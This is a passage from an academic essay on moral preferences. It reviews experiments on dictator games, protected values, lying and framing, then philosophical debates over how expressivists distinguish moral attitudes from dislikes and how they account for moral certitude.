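|---|---|---|
| The most for herself | 120 and 0 | 60 and 0 |
| Equal payments | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
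| The largest total | 120 and 0 | 0 and 120 |

Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the consistency conditions, and only three did so seriously. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 78% of simulated students choosing at random failed it with eight versions and 95% with eleven. Forty students kept everything, 25 always equalised the payments, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. Students gave more when giving cost them less. Out of 60 tokens, they gave away an average of 12.7 when each point for the stranger cost them two, 14.6 when it cost one, and 19.4 when it cost half a point. Eckel (2021), reviewing the experiment in a chapter also called *Giving according to GARP*, concludes that gifts respond to price and endowment much as purchases do.

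This is good evidence that most people's generosity with small sums fits a utility function. As with Ruth and Paul, it doesn't show why they give. The test also can't detect lexical priority. Someone who puts her own income first, and considers the stranger only to break ties, would keep every token in every version, just as a purely selfish person would. The assumption that more for both is better doesn't hold for everyone either. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed how the points were divided and let 34 students lower the value of every point, which reduced both people's payoffs. Eight did so at least once, mostly when the stranger was getting the larger share, so they gave up money to reduce the stranger's lead.

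### Menus that change what people give

In these experiments, dictators could give money but not take it. The review *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes an experiment in which the economist John List added the option of taking. The dictator had $10 and the stranger $5. When dictators could only give, up to $5, about 70% gave something, and many gave $2.50. When they could also take $1 from the stranger, gifts no longer clustered at $2.50 and the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar.

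Some people who would have given $2.50 seem to have given nothing once they could take a dollar. Like Sen's dinner guest, they violated contraction consistency, though here the extra option made people less generous. In related experiments, some dictators paid $1 to leave the game, which left them with less than they could have kept by staying and giving nothing.

A theorist can repair the ordering by treating "giving nothing when I could have taken" as a different option from "giving nothing". The danger is that such repairs can fit anything. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber reduced it by measuring the difference separately. They asked people to rate how socially appropriate each choice was, and paid them for guessing the most common rating. People rated giving nothing as far less inappropriate when the dictator could have taken money. Krupka and Weber then proposed that a person maximises

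u(a) = v(the money she gets from a) + γ × N(a)

where N(a) is the rated appropriateness of action a and γ is how much she cares about it. Because N comes from ratings and not from the choices it has to explain, the choices could have contradicted it. The formula has the same shape as Heath's combination of utility and norms, and like his, it lets enough money outweigh any norm.

### Values people refuse to trade

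Nobody in these experiments had to consider doing anything they thought forbidden. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied what they called protected values, which people say they would not trade for any benefit. *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2007) reports that people with a protected value about endangered species were more likely than others to judge that causing one extinction is as wrong as causing five. In a later study by Ilana Ritov and Baron, participants read that opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill two species downstream. Some refused to open it, and some said they would refuse even if it killed only one.

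As with Mac's refusal to murder, a utility function can represent this refusal if it includes an extra penalty for causing an extinction oneself. The judgement that one extinction is as wrong as five doesn't rule out a preference ordering either. A person may think that both acts violate the same prohibition equally and still prefer losing one species to losing five. Even if she were indifferent, her preferences could still form an ordering, because orderings can contain ties.

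The refusals may also depend on beliefs. Bartels mentions two explanations that colleagues were investigating. Some participants may not believe that the fish upstream will die, and others may think that following the rule will do more good in the long run. Anyone who refuses for one of these reasons may care only about outcomes but expect different ones from those in the story.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people judge someone who merely considers a forbidden trade. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a transplant to save a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Others read that he had to choose which of two boys to save. Participants thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time when choosing between the boys, but worse of him if he did so when choosing between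 a boy and money, even if he saved the boy.

No ranking of the outcomes can account for this, because the boy lives whether or not the administrator hesitates. We could rank "saving him at once" above "saving him after thinking about the price", but hesitation, like Colin's reasons for picking a school, isn't usually one of the options people choose between. The participants' answers fit Williams's engineer, who has no use for the information about her fee. But because the participants were judging somebody else, their answers don't show that their own choices would lack an ordering.

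*Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, reports how about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students responded to hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the participants' own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added a material benefit. This made participants who would not trade the sacred value for anything angrier and more supportive of violence. They were less hostile when the other side also made a painful symbolic concession. Participants who didn't hold the value sacred were less opposed to a deal when it included the material benefit, as they would be in an ordinary trade.

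The study is strong evidence that participants did not value a deal by adding the value of the money to the value of the land, since adding money could then never have made the deal worse. But giving up land for peace and selling it are different acts, and someone can consistently rank the sale lower. This explanation is more than a way to save the theory, because the effect of the symbolic concession suggests that participants cared about what an exchange would mean. However, the deals were hypothetical, and nobody knows how participants would have voted on a real one.

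In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how firmly people hold such values. People often ruled out a trade in general but then accepted it when the harm was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit. When the researchers asked people to think of counterexamples, some stopped claiming that the value was absolute. People who say they would never make a trade, whatever the benefit, may mean only that they would not make it in the cases they had in mind.

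Finding that people accept some trade-offs doesn't settle whether their preferences satisfy continuity. A person who won't cause an extinction for any benefit, but accepts a tiny chance of one to cure a disease, may have an ordinary utility function with a large penalty for extinction. She may equally have a lexical ranking and ignore risks below some threshold. To tell these apart, we would have to vary the probability in small steps and see whether the benefit she demands grows in proportion or whether suddenly no benefit is enough.

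Bartels also disputes that moral choice is rigid. In two of his studies, moral preferences changed more than non-moral ones when he altered what people attended to or how they thought about the options. He proposes that people with strong moral values care about both rules and consequences, so drawing attention to either can change which one guides their choice.

### Decisions that may never take effect

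The studies of protected values mostly relied on stories, which make it hard to know which outcomes people have in mind. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, devised a test with real money that works whatever outcomes people care about. They told each participant in advance how likely her decision was to take effect. If it didn't take effect, nobody would ever learn what she had decided.

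Suppose a participant has 20 francs and decides to give d francs to charity. With probability p her decision takes effect. Otherwise the charity gets a fixed amount k, whatever she decided. If she cares only about outcomes, the expected utility of her decision is

EU(d) = p × u(20 − d, d) + (1 − p) × u(20 − k, k)

The second term doesn't contain d, so her decision can't affect it. The best d is the one that maximizes u(20 − d, d), and it is the same for every p above zero. If giving 5 francs is best when her decision is certain to count, it is also best when there is one chance in a hundred that it will.

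The argument requires only a complete and transitive ranking and the principle of stochastic dominance, which Tarsney applied to uncertain promises, so it doesn't depend on expected utility theory. If she prefers the result of giving 5 francs to the result of giving 8, she should also prefer any chance of the first to the same chance of the second, all else being equal. Many people who violate the independence condition in Allais's problem still accept this principle.

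Now suppose that she also cares about the decision itself. She thinks she ought to give 8 francs, and deciding on less bothers her whether or not anyone finds out. As a simple illustration, let her maximise

V(d) = p × (20 − d) − (8 − d)²/4

Her best decision is then d = 8 − 2p. She gives about 6.1 francs when p is 15/16 and about 7.6 when p is 3/16. Generosity costs her money only if the decision takes effect, but a stingy decision bothers her either way, so she becomes more generous as p falls.

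Someone who always follows a strict rule, such as giving a tenth, wouldn't change her decision either. So if people don't change their decisions, we can't tell whether they care only about outcomes or only about their duty. If they do change them, they seem to care about both.

In the Zurich laboratory, participants had 20 francs in most sessions and could donate to Doctors Without Borders. They sealed their decisions in envelopes, and the experimenters spun a wheel to determine which to open and which to shred. The chance of opening was 15/16 for some participants and 3/16 for others. The experimenters opened 71 of the 264 envelopes. In those, participants donated an average of 25% of the money when the chance of opening was high and 38% when it was low.

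Chen and Schonger considered two other explanations. Participants might have given more when their gift was less likely to go through because they wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average. If so, they should have given less at low probability when the charity would receive everything by default. But as the probability fell, their donations rose from 20% to 34% with that default, and from 28% to 40% when the default was nothing. Participants might also have thought less carefully about decisions that were unlikely to count, but they spent about as long on those decisions as on the others.

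The laboratory experiment provides limited evidence because it had only 71 envelopes. Its main effect was significant only at the 10% level, although a comparison of medians gave a stronger result. Chen and Schonger also ran an online experiment in which 902 people could share 50 cents with the Red Cross, with a 1% to 100% chance that their decision would count. Average donations rose from 18% when the decision was certain to count to 27% when the chance was 1%, and the effect was significant at the 5% level. But the researchers could see every online decision. A participant who wanted to impress them would also have given more at low probabilities, because she would make the same impression whether or not she had to pay. The online result is therefore harder to interpret than the laboratory result, even though the sample was larger.

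The shredded envelopes don't rule out vanity, because people who enjoy thinking of themselves as generous can do so at little expected cost when they will probably keep the money. The result counts against every utility function that depends only on what happens after the decision, including effects on reputation, so it excludes more theories than List's experiment does. It doesn't count against preference orderings, because Chen and Schonger represent their mixed participants with a utility function that includes both the outcome and the decision.

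The probability can also be lowered to zero by making the choice hypothetical. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, compared real and hypothetical money among 1,195 people online. Answers about hypothetical money clustered more tightly around the equal split, although the researchers had expected them to be more scattered. They found the same pattern in a second experiment with 308 people and higher stakes. Perhaps people say what they think is right when it costs them nothing. But unlike Chen and Schonger's results, this one can't refute an outcome-based theory, because someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer one answer over another when no answer has an outcome.

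### The price of honesty

Experiments on lying offer another way to separate an act from its results, because people can reach the same payments by lying or by choosing openly. The economist Uri Gneezy told only one player, the sender, how two options would divide some money. The sender told the other player which option would earn that player more, and the other player then chose. When a successful lie would gain the sender $1 and cost the other player $10, 17% of senders lied. When it would gain the sender $10 at the same cost, 52% lied. Gneezy also had people choose directly between the same pairs of payments, without sending a message. The option that was better for themselves was chosen by 42% when it gained them $1 and by 90% when it gained them $10.

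The amounts of money were the same, so the money alone can't explain why people took less of it when they had to lie. A fixed penalty for lying can explain it. Someone with a penalty worth $4 would lie to gain $10 but not to gain $1. The increase in lying from 17% to 52% suggests that many people will lie for enough money, but not that everyone will, since nearly half of the senders still told the truth at the higher amount.

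Some people tell the truth even when a lie would give both players more money. Capraro and colleagues report that these people also tend to give more in dictator games, so they are not indifferent to how others fare. Their truth-telling rules out any utility function that depends only on the two payments and increases with both.

Rajna Gibson, Carmen Tanner and Alexander Wagner varied the cost of honesty more systematically in *Preferences for Truthfulness* (2013). Their participants played the head of a company who had to announce its earnings and would be paid more for exaggerating them. Fewer people told the truth as the cost of honesty rose. If everybody were either an economic type who lies whenever it pays or an ethical type who never lies, the same number would have told the truth at any cost above zero. The researchers therefore rejected the division into two types and concluded that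 people differ in how much they will give up to be truthful.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond seem to have found the opposite. In *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019), they combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants. Most participants had privately rolled a die or done something similar, and they received more money for reporting certain results. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and the size of the reward made little difference.

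If the only obstacle to lying were a fixed penalty, a larger reward should persuade more people to lie. But someone who reports the best possible result looks suspicious even if she really rolled it, perhaps more so when more money is at stake. After running new experiments, Abeler and his colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. Seeming honest is a consequence of what someone reports, though not a monetary one. So these studies are strong evidence against utility functions that depend only on money, but weaker evidence that people care about honesty regardless of its effects.

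### Choices that depend on wording

Experimenters can sometimes change what people choose without changing the payments, the options or the act. Valerio Capraro and David Rand did this with a game in which one person chooses between two ways of paying herself and two others. One option pays all three equally, and the other pays more in total but unequally. More people chose the option with the larger total when the researchers called it "more generous", and more chose the equal option when they called it "more fair".

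People also cooperate at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it is called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". The name may simply change what each player expects the other to do, and an outcome-based theory can allow for that. Capraro and Rand's result is harder to explain this way because only one person makes a decision and she has nobody else's behaviour to predict.

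Some reported framing effects have not been replicated consistently. Some experimenters found that dictators were more generous when the stranger started with the money and the dictator could take it, but several others did not. The evidence that morally loaded words affect choices is stronger. According to *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), researchers have replicated the effects of language many times in different settings. People also seem to anticipate these effects. When Capraro and colleagues let recipients choose which instructions the dictator would read, many picked wording that was likely to earn them more.

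Capraro and colleagues propose that utility should depend on how people describe their options as well as on the payments. They build on games in which a player assigns utilities to complete descriptions of a situation in some language, and the language may be coarser than the facts. One of their examples applies this to Allais's problem. People choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Let the utilities of $1 million, $5 million and nothing be 1, 3 and −10. With the exact probabilities, the gamble is worth

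(0.89 × 1) + (0.10 × 3) + (0.01 × −10) = 1.09

which is more than 1, so she should gamble. But suppose she thinks of the chances as "likely", "unlikely" and "slight", and treats these words as 0.9, 0.1 and 0.025. The gamble is then worth

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) + (0.025 × −10) = 0.95

and she takes the million. In the second choice, she has either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Both chances are "unlikely", so she goes for the $5 million. This is the pattern Allais described. The explanation comes at the cost of continuity, because a tiny change in probability can move a chance from one word to another and suddenly change the value of a gamble.

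Utilities of this kind can also leave a game without a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma, and each hates to live up to low expectations. If Alice knows that Bob expects her to defect, she would rather cooperate to prove him wrong. If he expects her to cooperate, she would rather defect. Alice's preferences are definite, but there is no equilibrium because Bob can't predict her choice correctly without changing what she wants to do.

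Language-based utility is also open to the old objection that it is empty, but the objection is weaker when researchers measure the moral meaning of the words independently, as Krupka and Weber did for actions. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found that people in a bargaining game turned down more offers when doing so was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff". They traced the difference to what people thought was morally right.

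Recent papers differ on how much morality explains behaviour in bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) attribute behaviour in such games partly to people's wish to follow their own standards of right and wrong. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) argue that, in their model, only a spiteful person rejects a positive offer, though moral concern raises the minimum she will accept. Both accounts explain behaviour by people's preferences, but they differ on what people care about.

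### What would defeat every ordering

To show that someone has no preference ordering at all, an experimenter would need that person to make conflicting choices among options she herself regards as the same. Studies of wording usually don't test for this, because each participant sees only one version. They show that two groups choose differently, which could happen even if every participant had a consistent ranking of the options as described. A participant who read both versions, agreed that they described the same payments and the same act, and still chose differently would be like someone who treats "200 are saved" differently from "400 die".

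The clearest failures of consistency are in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, where only a few dollars were at stake. The least consistent of the 176 students preferred one division of the money to another in one version of the game, then reversed that preference in a different version. The researchers would have had to shrink her budgets by 17% to remove the contradictions. Unless we redescribe the options, her choices don't fit any utility function that ranks more money above less. She may have been careless or changed her mind between decisions.

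None of these experiments is a good test of completeness, because participants had to answer even if they couldn't compare the options. One way to look for gaps in a person's ranking would be to improve one option slightly, for example by adding ten dollars, and ask again. If she was torn because the options were equally good, she should now prefer the improved one, but if she couldn't compare them, she may remain just as torn.

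## What distinguishes a moral attitude from a dislike

Someone who would rather not torment a dog and would rather not eat spinach may think that only tormenting the dog is wrong, but her choices alone don't show this. If moral judgements are beliefs, the difference is that she believes cruelty is wrong and has no such belief about eating spinach. Expressivists can't explain it that way, because they hold that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not primarily describe facts. Most of them are also non-cognitivists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists think that people who make moral statements typically express something closer to desire or disapproval than to belief. A dislike of spinach is also closer to desire than to belief, so expressivists have to explain what makes the attitude to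 cruelty a moral one.

Non-cognitivists need to explain what distinguishes a moral attitude from a dislike because they use attitudes to account for moral disagreement. If Leila condemns bullfighting and her brother defends it, they may agree on every fact about bulls and still disagree, because their attitudes clash. But some clashes have nothing to do with morality. Björnsson and McPherson's *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* gives the example of a sports fan who boos her own team for playing badly. She has a negative attitude to the team, but she needn't disagree with someone who thinks the players are morally beyond reproach.

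Bortolotti and Jefferson (2016), in *Moral Preferences*, argue against the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's version of the idea that moral attitudes are the ones that demand sacrifice. In one example, Jill visits a friend in hospital and would rather do so than see a film, so she does her duty without sacrifice. In another, Tim goes to the gym when he would like to stay on the couch and eat chocolate, which is a sacrifice but not a moral one. Bortolotti and Jefferson conclude that moral preferences don't differ from others in a principled way, but the examples support only the narrower conclusion that sacrifice isn't the difference.

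### Wanting others to feel the same

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson thought that people use moral language to influence each other. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), his rough model for "this is wrong" was "I disapprove of this; do so as well". Someone who dislikes spinach usually doesn't mind if other people enjoy it, but someone who disapproves of cruelty wants other people to disapprove too.

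People can also want others to share their dislikes. The fan may want the whole stand to boo with her. A father who hates the smell of spinach may teach his children to hate it so that nobody cooks it, although he doesn't think it wrong to eat. Stevenson could reply that not all disapproval is moral. He observed that a man who morally disapproves of some conduct may feel indignant at it in others and guilty about it in himself, whereas a man who merely dislikes it will only be displeased. The father wouldn't feel guilty if he came to enjoy spinach. But this reply uses guilt and indignation to distinguish the moral attitude from the dislike, and hardly relies on the wish for agreement.

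Simon Blackburn, a British expressivist, also considered attitudes towards other people's attitudes. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he described a staircase of attitudes, with simple likes and dislikes at the bottom. Further up, a person is hostile to anyone who does a certain thing, and further still, she is also hostile to people who don't share her hostility. Leila doesn't care who likes spinach, but she is angry with people who torment dogs and with anyone who doesn't mind it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, by contrast, had an attitude towards his own desires.

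Hostility towards people who don't share an attitude is neither necessary nor sufficient to make that attitude a moral one. A music snob may despise people who listen to a certain singer, and look down on friends who don't despise them, without thinking that anyone has done wrong. A tolerant person may think that gambling is wrong without resenting neighbours who disagree.

Blackburn replies that we shouldn't expect a neat boundary. Human emotions are so varied that an ethic may show itself in anger, in disdain or in "colourless administrative controls on conduct". Björnsson and McPherson object that Leila can feel disdain for an act without judging it wrong, so Blackburn still has to say which cases of disdain are moral. He suggests that moral attitudes share a history, having developed from some more basic attitude. In Antti Kauppinen's detailed theory of this kind, moral disapproval typically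 comes from imagining how an unbiased person would feel in the place of those affected. But if a society felt and spoke about wrongdoing much as we do, and its members reached their judgements by weighing up everyone's preferences instead, we would still take ourselves to agree or disagree with them about what is wrong.

### Norms for guilt and anger

Allan Gibbard made the connection with guilt more exact in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). In his view, an act is wrong, roughly, if it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him. To think a feeling rational is to accept norms that allow it, a state of mind Gibbard later described as a kind of plan. A moral judgement is therefore not itself a feeling. Suppose Leila's parents forbade dancing and she still feels guilty whenever she dances. If she accepts no norm that allows this guilt, she doesn't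 think dancing wrong. The theory also explains how someone can want you not to do something without thinking it wrong, if they wouldn't hold it against you if you did.

If guilt were simply the feeling of having done wrong, the explanation would be circular. Gibbard tries to avoid this by treating guilt and anger as natural patterns of feeling, expression and behaviour that we can recognise without already knowing what "wrong" means.

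Björnsson and McPherson, developing an argument by David Merli, describe a society much like ours in which people respond to wrongdoing with contempt and shame instead of resentment and guilt. They call much the same acts "wrong" and argue about much the same cases. It seems we could disagree with them about whether an act is wrong, but on Gibbard's theory they aren't making the same kind of judgement as we are. He could widen the theory to include any plan to punish. But another society might have no interest in punishing anyone and concentrate on preventing wrong acts, for instance by pointing out how they affect other people. If he widened the theory again to include any plan to prevent an act, it would also include the father's campaign against spinach.

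Gibbard can account for individual exceptions more easily. Some philosophers call acts wrong even though they think guilt and resentment are never appropriate. A defender of Gibbard can say that these philosophers intend to talk about the same subject as everyone around them, whose judgements do involve guilt. This reply doesn't help with a whole society that has never linked wrongness with guilt or resentment.

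### What moral judgements are for

Björnsson and McPherson give up the search for a single attitude that all moral judges share. They start from the typical judgement that an act is wrong, which has five features:

- Aversion: the person would prefer the act not to happen.
- Acceptance: she endorses the judgement, so the act doesn't merely feel wrong to her.
- Engagement: she treats her grounds as grounds for other people too and is ready to argue.
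- Grounds: she thinks that the act intentionally harms or endangers someone, or crosses a boundary on which cooperation depends.
- Social hostility: she is disposed to treat the wrongdoer worse, anywhere from withholding favours to ostracism, and to be less friendly to people who see nothing wrong.

A critic's judgement that a dancer ruined a performance can have the first three features. The other two, hostility and guilt, are distinctive of moral attitudes. Björnsson and McPherson suggest that these two occur together because they help people cooperate, whereas a dislike of spinach has no such role. Hostility discourages people from harming others, and it is less of a burden on each person when many share it. A wrongdoer who feels guilty shows that he may be safe to deal with again.

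The difficult cases are people who lack nearly all these features. A psychopath may say that murder is wrong without caring at all. Björnsson and McPherson compare moral judgements to hearts, which we classify by what they are for. A badly clogged heart is still a heart, and a depressed person's judgement can still be a moral judgement after it has stopped moving her. A psychopath's judgement is more like an artificial heart, because he intends it to count as a moral judgement and it resembles one. The comparison also explains why we hesitate to attribute moral judgements to a society that has always labelled the acts we call wrong out of mere curiosity. Its members never had working moral judgements, so their labels can't be damaged versions of them.

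Some groups have all five features on a small scale. Gang members, for example, may shun anyone who talks to the police and argue about who deserves to be shunned. Björnsson and McPherson call such judgements quasi-moral, because the grounds concern cooperation within the gang and outsiders have little reason to share the hostility. They accept that there is no sharp line. If a group objected to harm only when it was done to a religious elite, we might not know whether to say the group had a mistaken morality or none.

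This account handles the spinach example best of the four, but it depends on conjectures about human psychology that Björnsson and McPherson admit they made mostly from the armchair. Their claim that it supports non-cognitivism is less secure. Beliefs about right and wrong could also help people cooperate, so showing what moral judgements are for doesn't show that they aren't beliefs. Björnsson and McPherson reply that anyone who identifies moral judgements by what people believe will struggle to explain why we count such different beliefs as about the same thing.

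### How sure, how grave and how stable

Michael Smith presented a different problem in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, first published in 2002. Moral judgements vary in certitude (how sure a person is), importance (how good or bad she takes the thing to be), and robustness (how well her confidence survives new information and reflection). Desires seem to vary only in strength and in how stable that strength is. If stability accounts for robustness, strength has to represent both certitude and importance.

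Suppose Leila is almost certain that it is slightly wrong to tell a white lie about a friend's haircut. She is unsure whether eating meat is gravely wrong, and thinks that if it isn't, it isn't wrong at all. Let us put made-up numbers on her judgements:

| | How sure she is that it is wrong | How grave the wrong would be |
|---|---|---|
| White lie | 95% | 1 |
| Eating meat | 30% | 9 |

If these judgements are beliefs, the percentages in one column are her degrees of belief, and the gravity in the other is part of what she believes. If they are desires not to do these things, each has only one strength, and we have to decide what that strength measures.

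If strength measures certitude, Leila's desire not to lie is about three times as strong as her desire not to eat meat, which leaves out the possibility that eating meat is far worse. If it measures importance instead, her desire not to lie has a strength of 1 and her desire not to eat meat has a strength of 9, so she looks just like a campaigner who is certain that eating meat is gravely wrong.

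Multiplying the columns gives 0.95 for the lie and 2.7 for meat. These products may be a sensible measure of how much each judgement should influence her, as they would be for someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness. But Omar, who is certain that eating meat is a moderate wrong with a gravity of 2.7, also gets 2.7 for meat. If giving up meat would be a loss of 2 on this scale for each of them, both should give it up, because 2.7 is more than 2.

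Suppose each of them could read a book that would settle the question. Leila thinks there is a 30% chance that it will convince her to give up meat, a loss of 2, and a 70% chance that she can keep eating it with a clear conscience. Reading the book lowers her expected loss from 2 to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so it is worth 1.4 to her. It is worth nothing to Omar, who has no doubt to resolve. A single strength of 2.7 explains why both give up meat, but not why only Leila wants to read the book.

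A non-cognitivist might instead try to explain certitude as the stability of an attitude. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, reply that either can occur without the other. Someone may hold strong moral opinions that change with every newspaper she reads. Someone else may start with very low confidence that insects have rights and read a great deal on the subject, which makes her judgement more stable but leaves her confidence unchanged.

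Smith also considered appealing to preferences about preferences. The strength of Leila's desire not to eat meat would represent importance, and the strength of her desire to have that desire would represent certitude. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, reports two of Smith's objections. The assignment is arbitrary, since one could equally reverse it. It also gets motivation wrong, because the stronger second-order desire would always win, whereas a faint suspicion of a grave wrong should sometimes outweigh certainty about a slight one. MacAskill and colleagues add a case in which a demon will harm your family unless you desire always to keep your promises. You would then badly want to have that desire, but you needn't be at all certain that you have reason to keep all your promises.

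### Improved selves and ideal advisers

Lenman answered Smith by adding a belief to the desire. He suggests that when Leila wonders whether eating meat is wrong, she is wondering what an improved version of herself (say, one who is fully informed and very clever) would want her to do. The 30% is then her confidence that this improved self would want her not to eat meat, and the 9 is how strongly that self would want it. The theory is still non-cognitivist because, in calling that self improved, Leila expresses a desire to follow that self's advice. The strength of this desire is a third quantity, so she can be sure that something is gravely wrong and not care very much, which allows for weakness of will.

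Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, independently proposed a similar account that uses an ideal adviser, whom each speaker may imagine differently. One person's adviser is fully informed, and another's cares about justice or the word of God. Ridge mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect that considered reason and knowledge deeply harmful. They could still make moral judgements, even though they might have regarded their fully informed selves as Satanic.

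Both proposals leave out doubt about morality itself. Leila may be certain that her improved self would object to eating meat but wonder whether that makes it wrong, since knowing everything might only have made her squeamish. MacAskill and colleagues argue that Lenman's theory represents uncertainty about what a particular person would want, a factual matter, but not uncertainty about morality. Ridge anticipated the difficulty and replied that it concerns only a person's basic conception of the good, and that it isn't clear we can sensibly speak of degrees of confidence in that conception. But people do doubt their basic moral views. A utilitarian may start to wonder whether happiness is all that matters without changing her mind about what produces it.

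In 2007 Ridge tried to include this doubt by making certainty depend partly on how strong a person's desire to follow her adviser is compared with her other desires. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson raised several objections in 2009, including one about falling in love. Suppose Leila's desire to follow her adviser accounts for 60 of her 100 units of desire. She then falls in love, which adds 50 units of longing. Her desire to follow the adviser is now 60 of 150 units, or 40%, so by Ridge's measure she has become less sure that cruelty is wrong. Bykvist and Olson also asked what complete certainty would be, since a desire can always be stronger. In *Normative certitude for expressivists* (2018), Ridge found these objections powerful and looked for another approach.

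### Blame, ambivalence and bets

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that some versions of non-cognitivism can meet Smith's challenge. His solution uses an attitude that Mark Schroeder calls "being for". In this theory, to think that murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for murder, so both the strength of the attitude and the amount of blame can vary. Leila is strongly for blaming white liars a little and weakly for blaming meat-eaters a lot, which preserves both columns of the table.

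Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, reply that how strongly a person is for blaming an act can vary while their certitude that it is wrong stays the same. A utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong but oppose blaming murderers because he thinks blame reduces happiness. A listless person may be less strongly for everything, including praising charity, yet be as sure as ever that charity is right.

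"Moral Choice and the Language of Preference" also objects to how Sepielli defines complete certainty. Nobody can be more confident of anything than that it will either rain or not rain, and Sepielli similarly gives the maximum degree to being for either blaming or not blaming. By analogy, anyone who is less than fully for being happy would have to be more for "being happy or not being happy" than for being happy. It is hard to see how anyone could favour an empty alternative over happiness.

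John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder suggest that moral doubt partly resembles our hesitation over whether to call a man with thinning hair bald. Ridge objects that people agonise over whether they must give all their money to charity, but not over borderline cases of baldness, where they don't think there is anything left to find out. In *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2017) argue that this proposal has the same problem as earlier ones.

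Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, argues that desires have more to them than strength and stability. In 1972 the psychologist K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring people's positive and negative attitudes to something separately instead of on one scale from good to bad. This distinguishes a person who has strong feelings both ways from one who has none. Makins thinks such ambivalence can play the role of moral doubt. Leila would have a mild negative attitude to the white lie and almost no positive one, but strong negative and positive attitudes to eating meat.

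Ambivalence comes in degrees and is distinct from the strength of either attitude, but it is also distinct from doubt. Someone who breaks a solemn promise to save a life may be torn, with strong moral reasons on both sides, and still be certain that she is doing the right thing. Someone else might be in doubt about insects without being torn, because she doesn't care about the question.

In his 2018 paper, Ridge suggests that expressivists can say what their opponents say about confidence. Many theorists understand confidence roughly as a disposition to bet. For example, Leila might pay up to £3 for a ticket that pays £10 if eating meat is gravely wrong, and up to £9.50 for one that pays £10 if the white lie is slightly wrong. The prizes are equal, so the prices reflect how sure she is, not how grave the wrongs would be. Because some people dislike gambling or don't care about money, Ridge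 understands betting broadly, as risking one thing a person cares about for another. He argues that this disposition belongs to a person's whole way of thinking and choosing, so we needn't look for it in the structure of a single desire.

James Dreier once remarked that neither side of the debate can really explain what it would be to win a bet on a fundamental moral claim. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, a reply to Ridge, argues that Ridge's solution faces severe difficulties that his opponents avoid. Someone who thinks moral judgements are beliefs can at least say that Leila's ticket wins if her belief is true, even if nobody could ever check. An expressivist can use the same words but still has to explain what she is unsure about when she is unsure whether the ticket will win.

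### Moral conviction and strong opinion

Psychologists have studied the difference between moral and other attitudes by asking people which of their own attitudes are moral. In four studies published in 2005, Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis asked people how far their feelings about an issue reflected their core moral convictions. They separately measured how strong those attitudes were, including how extreme, important and certain. They could then estimate the effect of moral conviction among people whose attitudes were equally strong.

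People with more moral conviction wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them. They were less willing to have such a person as a friend, or even as the owner of a shop they used, and they sat further away. In group discussions, people who disagreed about an issue they considered moral were less cooperative and found it harder to agree on a procedure for resolving it. In two later studies, of the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, Skitka and Bauman found that moral conviction predicted whether people said they had voted or intended to vote, again after accounting for the strength of their attitudes and party attachment.

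These results count against the idea that a moral attitude is just a strong attitude. They also fit Björnsson and McPherson's claim that social hostility is typical of moral judgement. But if the questions about strength measured it imperfectly, some of the apparent effect of moral conviction could be due to strength. The voting studies also relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour. And because participants decided for themselves which attitudes were moral, the studies show that calling an attitude moral predicts something, but not why participants called it moral.

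### Do people treat moral claims as facts?

Perhaps people call an attitude moral when they think it is about something objective. In a 2008 paper, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave participants statements about facts, morality, social conventions and tastes. Participants said whether each statement was true, false or an opinion, and whether someone who disagreed with them must be mistaken or both could be right. Goodwin and Darley concluded that people treat moral beliefs "almost as objectively as scientific or factual beliefs". But answers varied a good deal between moral statements, and participants were much more likely to treat a statement about the wrongness of robbery as objective than one about abortion.

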